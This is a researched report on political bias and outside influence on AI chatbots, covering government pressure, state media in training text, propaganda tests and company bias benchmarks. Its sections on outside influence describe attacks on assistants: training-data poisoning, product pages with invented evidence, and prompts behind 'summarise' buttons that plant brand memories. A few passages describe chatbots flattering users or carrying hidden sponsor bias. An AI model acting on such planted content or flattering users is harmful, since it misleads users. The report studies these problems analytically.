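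Vague rules make this worse, for the same reason that they encourage Chinese companies to block too much. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, told the GSA that its draft relied on unclear standards and that language models can't be perfectly accurate. It asked for a duty to make "commercially reasonable efforts" instead. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others also objected to the revised draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). These companies would benefit from lighter duties, but they would also have to guess what an official might punish.

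How much pressure the order creates depends on what a company would lose by ignoring it. Direct sales may not be a large part of that, since in August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. But the government can do more than cancel a contract. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, Trump called it a "radical left, woke" company and ordered agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said he no longer considered it a threat to national security. The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not what Claude tells people about politics, but it showed other companies what they could lose in a conflict with the administration.

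### Whether companies have changed their answers

No public evidence shows that an American company changed its chatbot's political answers because of the order. If the Washington Post's analysis is right, the order had not moved the leading models far to the right after a year. But the contract clauses were not yet in general use then, and a company could also sell the government a version of its model with a different system prompt.

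It would be hard to prove that the order caused a change, because companies have other reasons to adjust their models. In April 2025, three months before Trump signed the order, Meta said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it was trying to remove this bias from its Llama models. Meta may have wanted more accurate answers, more users who are conservative, or better relations with the new administration, and any of these motives could have led to the same model.

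American states have also threatened AI companies. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a conservative website asked chatbots to rank recent presidents on antisemitism and some put Trump last. Bailey suggested that such answers might be deceptive business practices. He included Microsoft even though its chatbot, Copilot, had declined to rank the presidents. Refusing to answer therefore doesn't reliably protect a company from such demands, but companies can still learn which answers attract an investigation.

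The clearest case of a company responding to a government complaint comes from India. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it replied that some experts had described his policies that way. A minister said the answer broke Indian law, and Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem. Google seems to have acted without waiting for a court to decide whether the answer was illegal. The next month the government told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable AI models in India, but it dropped that requirement two weeks later.

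### Speed, visibility and reversal

| Who applies the pressure | How quickly answers can change | What users can see | How someone could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An owner, as with Grok | Overnight, through the system prompt | The prompt, if the owner publishes it | Delete the instruction, or retrain the model |
| A government that controls launches, as in China | Before launch, and again after an inspection | Refusals, but often not omissions or false answers | Change the law and retrain the model |
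| A government as customer, as in the US | Months or years through contracts, sooner if companies act early | The rules, but not necessarily what vendors disclose or change | Revoke the order, and retrain any model that changed |

An owner can change an AI's answers faster than anyone else, but hurried changes are also the easiest to notice. The "white genocide" replies lasted only hours because they appeared under questions about baseball, where users quickly noticed them. A cautious owner could use post-training instead, which would take longer but leave no written instruction for users to find.

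China's restrictions are the hardest for a company to refuse, since it can't legally launch there without complying. But others can sometimes remove the restrictions by retraining the models, because some Chinese developers publish their models' weights. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects China censors. Published weights can also spread the restrictions, because a foreign company that builds a product on a Chinese model may pass them on without realising it.

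The American contract rules took 15 months to get from Trump's signature to the GSA's clause. The rules could produce useful information, because a vendor may have to show an agency the system prompt and bias tests that the public never sees. But vendors give this material to the same government that decides whether their answers are acceptable, and the memo doesn't require agencies to publish it.

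M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, and a later president could revoke the order sooner. A later president could also keep the rules and apply them to different opinions. The memo would need little rewording, because its version of the neutrality principle bans "ideological dogmas" without mentioning DEI.

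## Can outsiders bias an AI system without its owner's consent?

A government or company can also influence a chatbot without owning, regulating or paying its developer. It can target the text the model learns from, the web pages the chatbot looks up, or the notes it stores about a user. A mattress maker could publish hundreds of articles praising its own beds and hope that developers use them in pretraining. It could write a web page designed to stand out when a chatbot searches for beds. It could also trick a customer's chatbot into saving a note that the brand is trustworthy.

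Training text can affect the answers every user gets, but only once a developer trains a new model on it. A web page can affect answers as soon as the chatbot's search tool finds it, though only for questions that lead the tool to that page. A stored note affects one person, but it can influence any later conversation in which the chatbot uses it.

### State media in training text

The best evidence on training text concerns governments that control their country's press. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe six studies, five of them about China. They argue that when a government fills the press with its own message, that message also ends up in the text that models learn from and makes their answers more favourable to the government.

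The researchers began with text that they knew the Chinese state had written or selected: about 531,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and about 199,000 articles from an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's ideas. They then looked for the same wording in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. Of its 189 million Chinese-language documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) shared long sequences of words with the state material. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the subject. For football and the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

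Matching documents were 41 times as common as pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. That comparison is a little unfair, because it counts copies of the state material but only Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers also counted text copied from Wikipedia, the ratio fell to 12 to one.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so Waight and colleagues tested the companies' models indirectly. They took 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the state material, gave each model the first half, and checked whether it produced the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from elsewhere on the Chinese web. The models had probably learned the phrases in training, though perhaps from copies on other sites.

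### Whether the text changes the answers

To test whether training on state media causes a model to become more favourable to the state, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, a Meta model trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining with different Chinese texts. They trained one copy on scripted state news, another on unscripted state-controlled news that covered similar topics, and a third on general web text that included neither. They then gave all the copies the same post-training in English and used GPT-4o to compare their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version that had no extra Chinese text.

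After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government in nearly 80% of comparisons in Chinese, where 50% would have meant no difference. The other two sets of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When the researchers asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on general web text both answered that it was. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

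This is the only one of the six studies that shows cause and effect, because the researchers chose what each copy learned from and kept the rest of the training the same. It doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial model. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* cautions that recently added documents, as these were, influence models more. Llama 2 also had little other Chinese text to balance them. The 80% figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much.

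### The same question in two languages

The extra training had its largest effect on answers in Chinese. If commercial models had learned from the same kind of text, their answers should also be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 questions in both languages and translated the answers. Nine research assistants then compared the answers without knowing which language each was originally written in. For questions about China, they picked the answer originally written in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, about what chance would produce.

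GPT-4o and two Claude models showed the same pattern when AI models served as judges. The pattern also appeared with questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The last study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The researchers asked four models about 134 questions on each country's politics, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government when answering in the national language rather than English. For the countries with the freest press, the language made little difference, or the answers in the national language were slightly more critical of the government.

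These comparisons are correlational, since nobody changed a country's press or a commercial model's training text. People might write more warmly about their own country whatever its government does, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues ruled out another explanation, that some languages produce more positive answers about everything, by asking about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. The pattern disappeared. Their case depends on both a causal result from a small model and patterns in large models that are consistent with it.

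By the time the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026, the companies had retired the commercial models it covered, so the researchers repeated the tests on newer ones. *Model Audit*, a page on their companion website, reports results for nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The gap was small for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, because its English answers were strongly favourable too. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the link with press freedom also held.

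The researchers left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. This matters most for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused more than a fifth of the questions in the Chinese-English comparison. According to *Memorization Evidence*, newer models also completed more of the state phrases from memory. Some of that increase may come from the method, because the researchers let the newer models write longer replies, told them to continue the text without comment, and counted a match anywhere in the reply.

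Good Authority reports no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence AI models in the past. China's press scripts were meant for Chinese readers. But state outlets often make their articles free, while many independent newspapers charge for theirs, and some have sued AI companies for using them. A developer that collects whatever is free will tend to collect more of the government's version.

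### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots involves the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024. A year later, Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and was aimed at chatbots rather than human readers (*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025).

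NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories spread by a Russian fake news network, and the chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* adds that they identified the stories as disinformation in 48% of cases and gave inconclusive answers in 18%. As evidence of intent, Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But propagandists have a reason to exaggerate their influence to the officials who fund them.

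The Pravda network's content may also reach training text indirectly, through Wikipedia. Developers commonly train models on Wikipedia, and DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles cited Pravda sites as sources.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result in April 2025. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland to get 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported the false claims. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), almost all from Copilot. Most of these 34 disputed the claim or called it unverified, but about a third of those that didn't support it presented the Pravda site as one side of conflicting reports.

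Nearly all the citations came in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream news hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute them more to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, than to deliberate manipulation. A chatbot that searches for such a topic finds mainly unreliable pages, whether or not anyone wrote them to influence chatbots.

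Alyukov and colleagues reason that a successful campaign would have produced Pravda citations for all kinds of questions. But a campaign could also target data voids, which are topics with little reliable coverage, or create them. An invented story starts out in a data void because reporters don't cover it until they notice people talking about it. Lawfare describes false claims that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought luxury properties, including a casino hotel in Cyprus. At first, someone who searched for his name and the hotel's might have found only the propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids, so a deliberate campaign and data voids are compatible explanations.

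### Why the tests disagree

Chatbots did well in a later test. In July 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran, and the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise.

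The chatbots also failed less often than ordinary search engines. NPR counted a search engine as failing if the only relevant results on the first page repeated the false story. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the chatbots or the search engines, and those from Microsoft's Bing failed more than half the time.

Two recent chatbot models did much worse on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such subjects. Each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers.

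| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | False stories spread by the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated the story |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Five of NewsGuard's questions, five on similarly narrow claims, three on widely debunked claims | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | Recent false stories, half asked neutrally and half as if the story were true | About 25% failed to debunk the story fully |
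| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated contested or false claims |

The choice of chatbots may explain some of the gap between the first two results. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers to Alyukov and colleagues, far more than the others, and NewsGuard tested six more chatbots than they did. Better models can't explain the gap, since the tests took place within weeks of each other. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers as failures even though they had flagged a claim as disinformation. NewsGuard had a separate category for debunked stories, but outsiders can't check how it classified each answer without its full list of questions and scoring rules.

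The 5% figure has its own weakness, because 416 answers to 13 questions are much weaker evidence than answers to 416 different questions would be. NPR's figure isn't directly comparable with either, because NPR counted partly right but muddled answers as failures.

The mix of questions in a test can change the result even when the chatbot stays the same. Suppose a chatbot repeats 70% of false claims about subjects that only propaganda covers and 2% of those about well-covered subjects. In a test with equal numbers of questions on each, the rate would be 36%. If only one question in ten were about the first kind of subject, it would be about 9%. Both figures would be correct, but they wouldn't measure how often users will meet propaganda, because that depends on what they ask.

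Google told NPR that questions like those in its test are rare. That is probably true of the average user, but someone who has just seen a false story on social media is much more likely to ask about it.

The language of the question matters too. NPR asked its questions in English. In another NewsGuard test, 11 AI tools repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*).

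The newest large study, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), supports the more reassuring results. It reports that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested. When they do give the Kremlin's view, they question it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the earlier alarm mainly to tests that used few models and few questions. Their result is good news for questions about Ukraine, which thousands of journalists cover, but it may not apply to questions about a local election or an obscure company.

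### Pages written to win recommendations

Businesses have long adjusted their websites to rank higher in search results. Some now write pages that AI systems are more likely to recommend, a practice called generative engine optimisation. It can be harmless, as when a mattress maker states its sizes and prices more clearly. It becomes a problem when the page misleads the model about the product.

*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) measured how much the wording of a product description can affect AI recommendations. Chu and Hou gave three AI models a list of ten skincare products, one from a well-known brand and nine from made-up brands. When all ten had the same price, rating and ingredients, the models recommended the well-known brand every time. Chu and Hou then added authoritative language, including invented clinical evidence, to one made-up brand's description. The well-known brand's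 share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8%.

The false evidence had the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars in customer ratings, and it cost nothing to write. Pressure to buy before stocks ran out had much less effect. GPT-4o-mini became steadily more likely to recommend the made-up brand as the claims grew more aggressive, but Claude Sonnet recommended it 14% of the time with subtle claims, 55% with moderate ones and only 9% with aggressive ones.

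The advantage shrank as more brands copied the tactic. The well-known brand recovered to 55% of recommendations when three of the made-up brands used it, and to 94% when all nine did. But brands that didn't use the tactic got no recommendations once their rivals used it. Each seller therefore has a reason to exaggerate, even though almost none gains when everyone does it. Honest small companies would be hurt most, because they aren't well known and don't invent clinical trials.

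Chu and Hou gave the product descriptions directly to the models, whereas a real seller would first have to get its page into the chatbot's search results. When useful information was available, the models responded mostly to that. Across a range of products, price, ratings and reviews explained 82% of the variation in rankings, and brand name explained about 1%. False evidence is most likely to succeed when products are otherwise hard to tell apart.

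This kind of influence also bypasses a chatbot's advertising rules, because the seller pays the owner nothing and its claims appear in the chatbot's answer without an ad label.

### Recommendations planted in memory

Some companies try to influence what a user's chatbot remembers. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found over 50 different promotional prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Many were behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page. Clicking one opened the user's AI assistant with a prewritten request that also asked it to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend.

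If this works, the assistant treats the company's request as the user's own preference. Someone who clicked a button on a mattress maker's blog in March might ask for advice about beds in June and be recommended that company, with no reason to connect the recommendation to the click. A researcher who asked the same question from a new account would get an unbiased answer, so ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the problem.

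Every case that Microsoft found came from a real business, not from hackers or scammers. The businesses included health and financial services and a computer security company. Free software tools make it easy to add such buttons to a website, and the tools' makers advertise them as a way to get more mentions from AI systems.

Microsoft counted attempts but didn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants changed their recommendations. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Microsoft also sells both an AI assistant and security software, so it has reasons to publicise the threat and to stress that its own defences work. Users can look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, but they first have to suspect tampering.

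### The owner's share of the responsibility

A chatbot's owner doesn't ask for these biases or earn commission from them. But it chooses the training text, the search system and the rules for saving memories, so it decides how much to spend on preventing outside influence. Most of the harm from a biased answer falls on users, and the owner loses little if users don't notice, so even a well-meaning owner may spend too little.

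The team behind TildeOpen, a model for European languages, removed websites under EU sanctions from its training text, including the Pravda network, and filtered Russian-language pages on certain topics. GDI suggests that chatbots could exclude state propaganda sites using a regularly updated list. Such a list would help against a known network, but much less against text that others have copied. In the study by Waight and colleagues, only 12% of the documents that matched Chinese state media came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would have left about 2.7 million matching documents. Filtering also can't restore criticism that a government has already censored.

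Companies can easily fix the failures that journalists show them. After NPR shared its failed searches with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. Neither change shows that the products would do better on the next false story. Making more reliable text available is a more lasting remedy. A University of Zurich researcher told NPR that fact-checking articles can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training text. AI companies could pay for more fact-checking, though a rival that trained on the same articles would benefit without paying.

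Filtering also gives the owner more control over which views its chatbot learns. *TildeOpen LLM* justifies the extra filtering by arguing that Russian web pages on certain topics disproportionately repeat the state's position because Russian law suppresses other views. That is a good reason to treat those pages differently, but an owner could use the same method to remove opinions it merely disliked, and users could not easily tell.

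## Can an AI system be neutral, and who decides?

A developer that filters Russian state media out of its training text may see this as removing propaganda, while a Kremlin official would call it censorship. Anyone who calls an answer biased is comparing it with some idea of what the answer should have been. Arguments about AI and politics usually rely on one of four standards:

- accuracy, where the facts are settled
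- equal treatment of requests from opposing sides
- acceptance of the answer by people on both sides
- freedom from undisclosed interests

These standards can give different verdicts on the same answer.

### One question judged four ways

People who ask a chatbot whether the United States should use soldiers to guard its border with Mexico won't all word the question the same way. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which describes the company's own bias test, includes questions from a user who says the country is "being invaded" and asks why it doesn't use the military, and from another who asks why it is funding "racist border militarization".

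Neutrality requires more than accuracy. A chatbot asked about deploying soldiers at the border can be right or wrong about what the law allows them to do and what the deployment would cost. But no fact determines how much danger to asylum seekers is acceptable in return for fewer illegal crossings. The chatbot could also give a one-sided answer without saying anything false, by describing only migrants' deaths or only smugglers' crimes.

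Equal treatment means that a chatbot asked for an essay in favour of sending soldiers writes one as good as it would write against sending them. A tester can check this without knowing which policy is better. But a chatbot that tells every user they are right also treats both sides alike, and two equally convincing essays can hide that one side has much better evidence.

A tester applies the standard of acceptance by showing a chatbot's answer to Republicans and Democrats and asking whether it seems slanted. If a correct figure embarrasses one party, its supporters may object, and the chatbot could satisfy them by leaving the figure out.

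Whether an answer is free from undisclosed interests depends on the reason for it. Suppose the chatbot's owner sells drones to the border agency and instructs the chatbot to mention how useful they are. Everyone who asks gets a fair summary with one true sentence about drones, included because the owner sells them.

| Answer about the border | Accurate? | Treats both sides alike? | Do both sides accept it? | Free of undisclosed interests? |
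|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fair summary with a true sentence promoting the owner's drones | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| Agreement with whatever the user believes | Often not | Yes | Yes, unless they compare answers | Depends on why the owner allows it |
| A fair summary with a correct figure that embarrasses one party | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A case for sending soldiers, from a chatbot sold as conservative | Possibly | No | No | Yes, if it has no hidden sponsor |

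The sentence about drones is the clearest sign of capture, yet the answer that contains it passes the other three standards.

### How companies test their own models

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether a model treats opposing political sides equally. The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with one request in each pair from each side. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judges whether the tested model's two replies are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

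In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, reports 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 94.9% for Mythos 5, both without a system prompt. If each pair either passes or fails, Mythos 5.1 failed about 23 pairs and Mythos 5 about 69.

A model can treat both sides alike without telling each user about the other side. In the 2025 test, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its replies and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

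OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from emotional and liberal to emotional and conservative. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. A chatbot that agreed with everybody could pass a test of equal treatment but would do badly on this one, because amplifying the user's view counts as a fault.

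OpenAI's older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotional liberal questions biased the answers more than emotional conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias, but that total includes responses about recipes and computer code. If only 1% of responses concerned politics, the rate of bias among political responses could be nearly 1%.

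### The trouble with grading yourself

Each company defined fairness, wrote the questions, graded the answers with its own model and published the results. Both also had a reason to want a good score. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic released its test while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

Anthropic took steps that make its results easier to trust. It published the questions and grading instructions, and its first results put two competitors slightly ahead of Claude. It also repeated some of the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. In a similar test, human graders agreed 85% of the time.

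But two models can agree because they share a bias. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified far-left content 19.2% of the time and far-right content 2.0%. Grading pairs of replies is a different task, so the same errors may not affect Anthropic's scores, but agreement between models can't rule them out.

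Small choices also affect the scores. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, because GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed a pair in which one reply was polite but didn't do what the user had asked. The comparison between companies was also uneven, because Claude had a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed and GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Gemini still came first.

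An even-handed answer can also be wrong. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports a Forum AI study in which 90% of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error. Because an answer could fail in any of three ways, the 90% doesn't contradict Anthropic's scores, but a chatbot that scores high for even-handedness can still get facts wrong or choose poor sources.

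Outside reviewers would help judge whether an AI system is neutral. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) named three organisations that were reviewing how the company's models handle free expression, including political conversations.

### What users perceive

OpenAI's researchers expected the public to see more bias than their test found, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had already asked the public. They gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, removed the models' names, and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs.

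Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 such evaluations. Republicans and Democrats agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, users perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

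The Democrats' judgment that the models favour their own side is more persuasive, because people rarely complain of a bias towards their own side. But an accurate answer can still seem slanted if the facts suit one party. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall think this effect explains little of their result, because most of their questions involved trade-offs between values that facts can't settle.

When told to be neutral, the models gave answers that users, especially Republicans, found less left-leaning and more satisfying. So at least some of the slant was easy to remove.

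### Why the tests disagree

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes the Washington Post's test, which used questions from this research. The Decoder reports that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, less than the "almost all" implied by the Taiwanese summary of the test.

The Post limited answers to 30 words, according to *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, AInauten's summary of the article. That leaves little room for a second side, and few people want such short answers to political questions. But Gemini 3.1 Pro included arguments from both sides in more than 90% of its answers, so the limit can't fully explain one-sided answers.

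Swedish researchers reached a different conclusion by giving models more natural tasks. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), they had six models write essays, opinion pieces and social media posts before Sweden's September election. The models wrote about 148,000 texts on 107 issues, across 77 kinds of task. The researchers classified each text as for, against or neutral, then compared the results with the parties' positions.

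Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models favoured no single party, and that GPT's texts were mostly neutral. Grok 4.3 stood out on migration, crime and gender. The same version came first in Vetto's neutrality test.

Tests of OpenAI's models alone cover almost the whole range of possible verdicts:

| Test | What the testers judged | Result for OpenAI's models |
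|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Answers to neutral and emotional questions | Little bias, and 30% less than before |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Replies to opposed requests | 89%, fifth of six models |
| Polarization Research Lab, 2025 | Pairs of answers, as seen by Americans | The most slanted |
| Schaul, June 2026 | Arguments in answers of up to 30 words | 80% purely left-leaning |
| Chalmers University of Technology, autumn 2026 | Essays, posts and other texts about Swedish issues | Mostly neutral |

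These results can all be correct, because they concern several versions of GPT, and a model that takes a side in a 30-word answer may present both sides in an essay. The political centre also differs between countries, so a position that looks moderate in Stockholm may look left-wing in Texas. People who want to call ChatGPT biased or fair can therefore find a test that supports either claim.

The results of equal-treatment tests also depend on which requests the testers pair. Meta's Oversight Board, which independently reviews the company's content decisions, asked ten models to criticise governments. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five protest flyers requested about Donald Trump but refused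 all five about Xi Jinping. Anthropic's test deals mainly with American politics, so it could miss this difference.

### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no system can be completely neutral. Every answer about politics takes some position, and even refusing to answer can help one side. A chatbot that won't discuss soldiers at the border, for example, may help whichever side benefits from people knowing less. The training text and the people who rate a model's replies also introduce biases, and judging whether an answer is neutral requires a view of what neutrality is.

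Fisher and colleagues still think that developers should try to approximate neutrality, which the philosopher Joseph Raz described as a matter of degree. A chatbot can present several reasonable views, decline some questions or be open about its bias. Each method has drawbacks. Presenting several views, for instance, makes answers longer and requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable.

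Companies can still be held responsible for bias even if no AI system is perfectly neutral, just as a football league can punish a referee who takes money from a club even though no referee is perfectly impartial. A company can't dismiss a complaint as a demand for the impossible when it could easily have done better. Llama 4 scored 66% on a test where Gemini scored 97%, so a better score was achievable, and a short instruction reduced the slant that Americans perceived.

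### Why perceived neutrality attracts pressure

In the British experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, a chatbot was half as persuasive once people had read its instructions. If that result carried over, a campaign willing to pay £10 million for hidden persuasion would pay only about £5 million once users could read the instructions.

An AI system's reputation for neutrality raises the price its owner can charge for biasing its advice. It may also attract more honest business, which gives the owner more to lose if the public discovers the bias. The temptation to sell bias grows only if its price rises faster than the profit from honest business.

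A government can pressure a chatbot's owner just by demanding neutrality. Nobody can prove that a model is perfectly neutral, so an official can always find an answer to complain about. Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that the Trump administration demanded models free of ideological bias without explaining how to measure that bias or avoid censorship. He argues that until better tools exist, technology executives will decide the models' politics by default.

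Brookings tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that all but Grok had not changed significantly in response to the new politics in Washington. It warned that pressure to please the administration by leaning right would undermine trust. Users who already see a left-leaning slant might welcome a correction, but they could not tell whether a company had changed its answers to make them fairer or only to protect its government contracts.

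People may also see bias in a true answer they dislike, just as Trump called a weak jobs report rigged. If companies judged neutrality only by complaints, the people who complained most would gain the most influence over the answers.

### Telling a value judgement from corruption

Every political answer depends on some value judgement, so a value judgement alone doesn't make an answer corrupt. Two questions help to identify corruption. Would the system's owner apply the same rule if the people or parties changed places? And has the owner told users what the rule is and who asked for it?

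Anthropic has published its aim that Claude should avoid giving unsolicited political opinions. The rule applies to both sides, and anyone who thinks an adviser should take a stand on abortion can read it. Grok's instruction to ignore certain sources about Musk and Trump was also public. That made it easier to discover, but the instruction was still unfair because it protected only those two men.

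The same distinction applies to shopping. A chatbot can openly favour cheaper mattresses for everyone, which is a judgement about how people should spend their money. If it secretly favours firm mattresses because a sponsor makes them, it is corrupt, even when a customer needs a firm mattress and gets good advice.

Some rules are harder to classify. Suppose a company stops its chatbot from ranking presidents because an attorney general has threatened to investigate it. The new rule treats every president alike, and the company may publish it, but users who don't know about the threat will probably take it for ordinary caution. Investigators couldn't discover the reason by testing the chatbot's answers. They would need the company's emails or an employee willing to talk.

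## How does trust fall, and can it be regained?

If an employee does talk, users learn that someone had a hidden reason for shaping their chatbot's answers. Many people believe that trust lost this way takes much longer to rebuild than it took to lose. In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic wrote that trust is usually created slowly but "can be destroyed in an instant by a single mishap". Experiments partly support him, but people often keep using an adviser they trust less.

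### Good news and bad news

Bad news lowered trust more than good news raised it in a study by Slovic and colleagues, which Eiser and White (2006) describe in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*. The researchers gave people 45 statements about the management of a nuclear power plant, such as that it kept good records or that its record keeping was poor, and measured how each one affected trust in the managers.

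Later studies found exceptions. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, reanalysed Slovic's data and found that the gap between the effects of bad and good news on trust was smaller for policies than for single events. In their own study of the drug industry, good policies raised trust more than bad ones lowered it. White and Eiser think people respond to how much a piece of news reveals. For example, a rule about record keeping covers thousands of records, while one lost file may be a fluke.

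People's existing opinions also affect how they interpret good and bad news. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Supporters and opponents both interpreted events to fit their beliefs, while people in the middle gave bad news more weight than good. These studies used questionnaires about nuclear power, food and drugs, so they don't show how people would treat a chatbot they use every day.

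### Dishonesty and mistakes

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) explains why a dishonest act can damage trust more than a mistake. One failure is weak evidence of incompetence, because skilled people sometimes perform badly. But people assume that honest people don't cheat, so they take a single act of cheating as strong evidence of dishonesty. Good behaviour is weak evidence of honesty, because dishonest people also behave well when it benefits them or when someone is watching.

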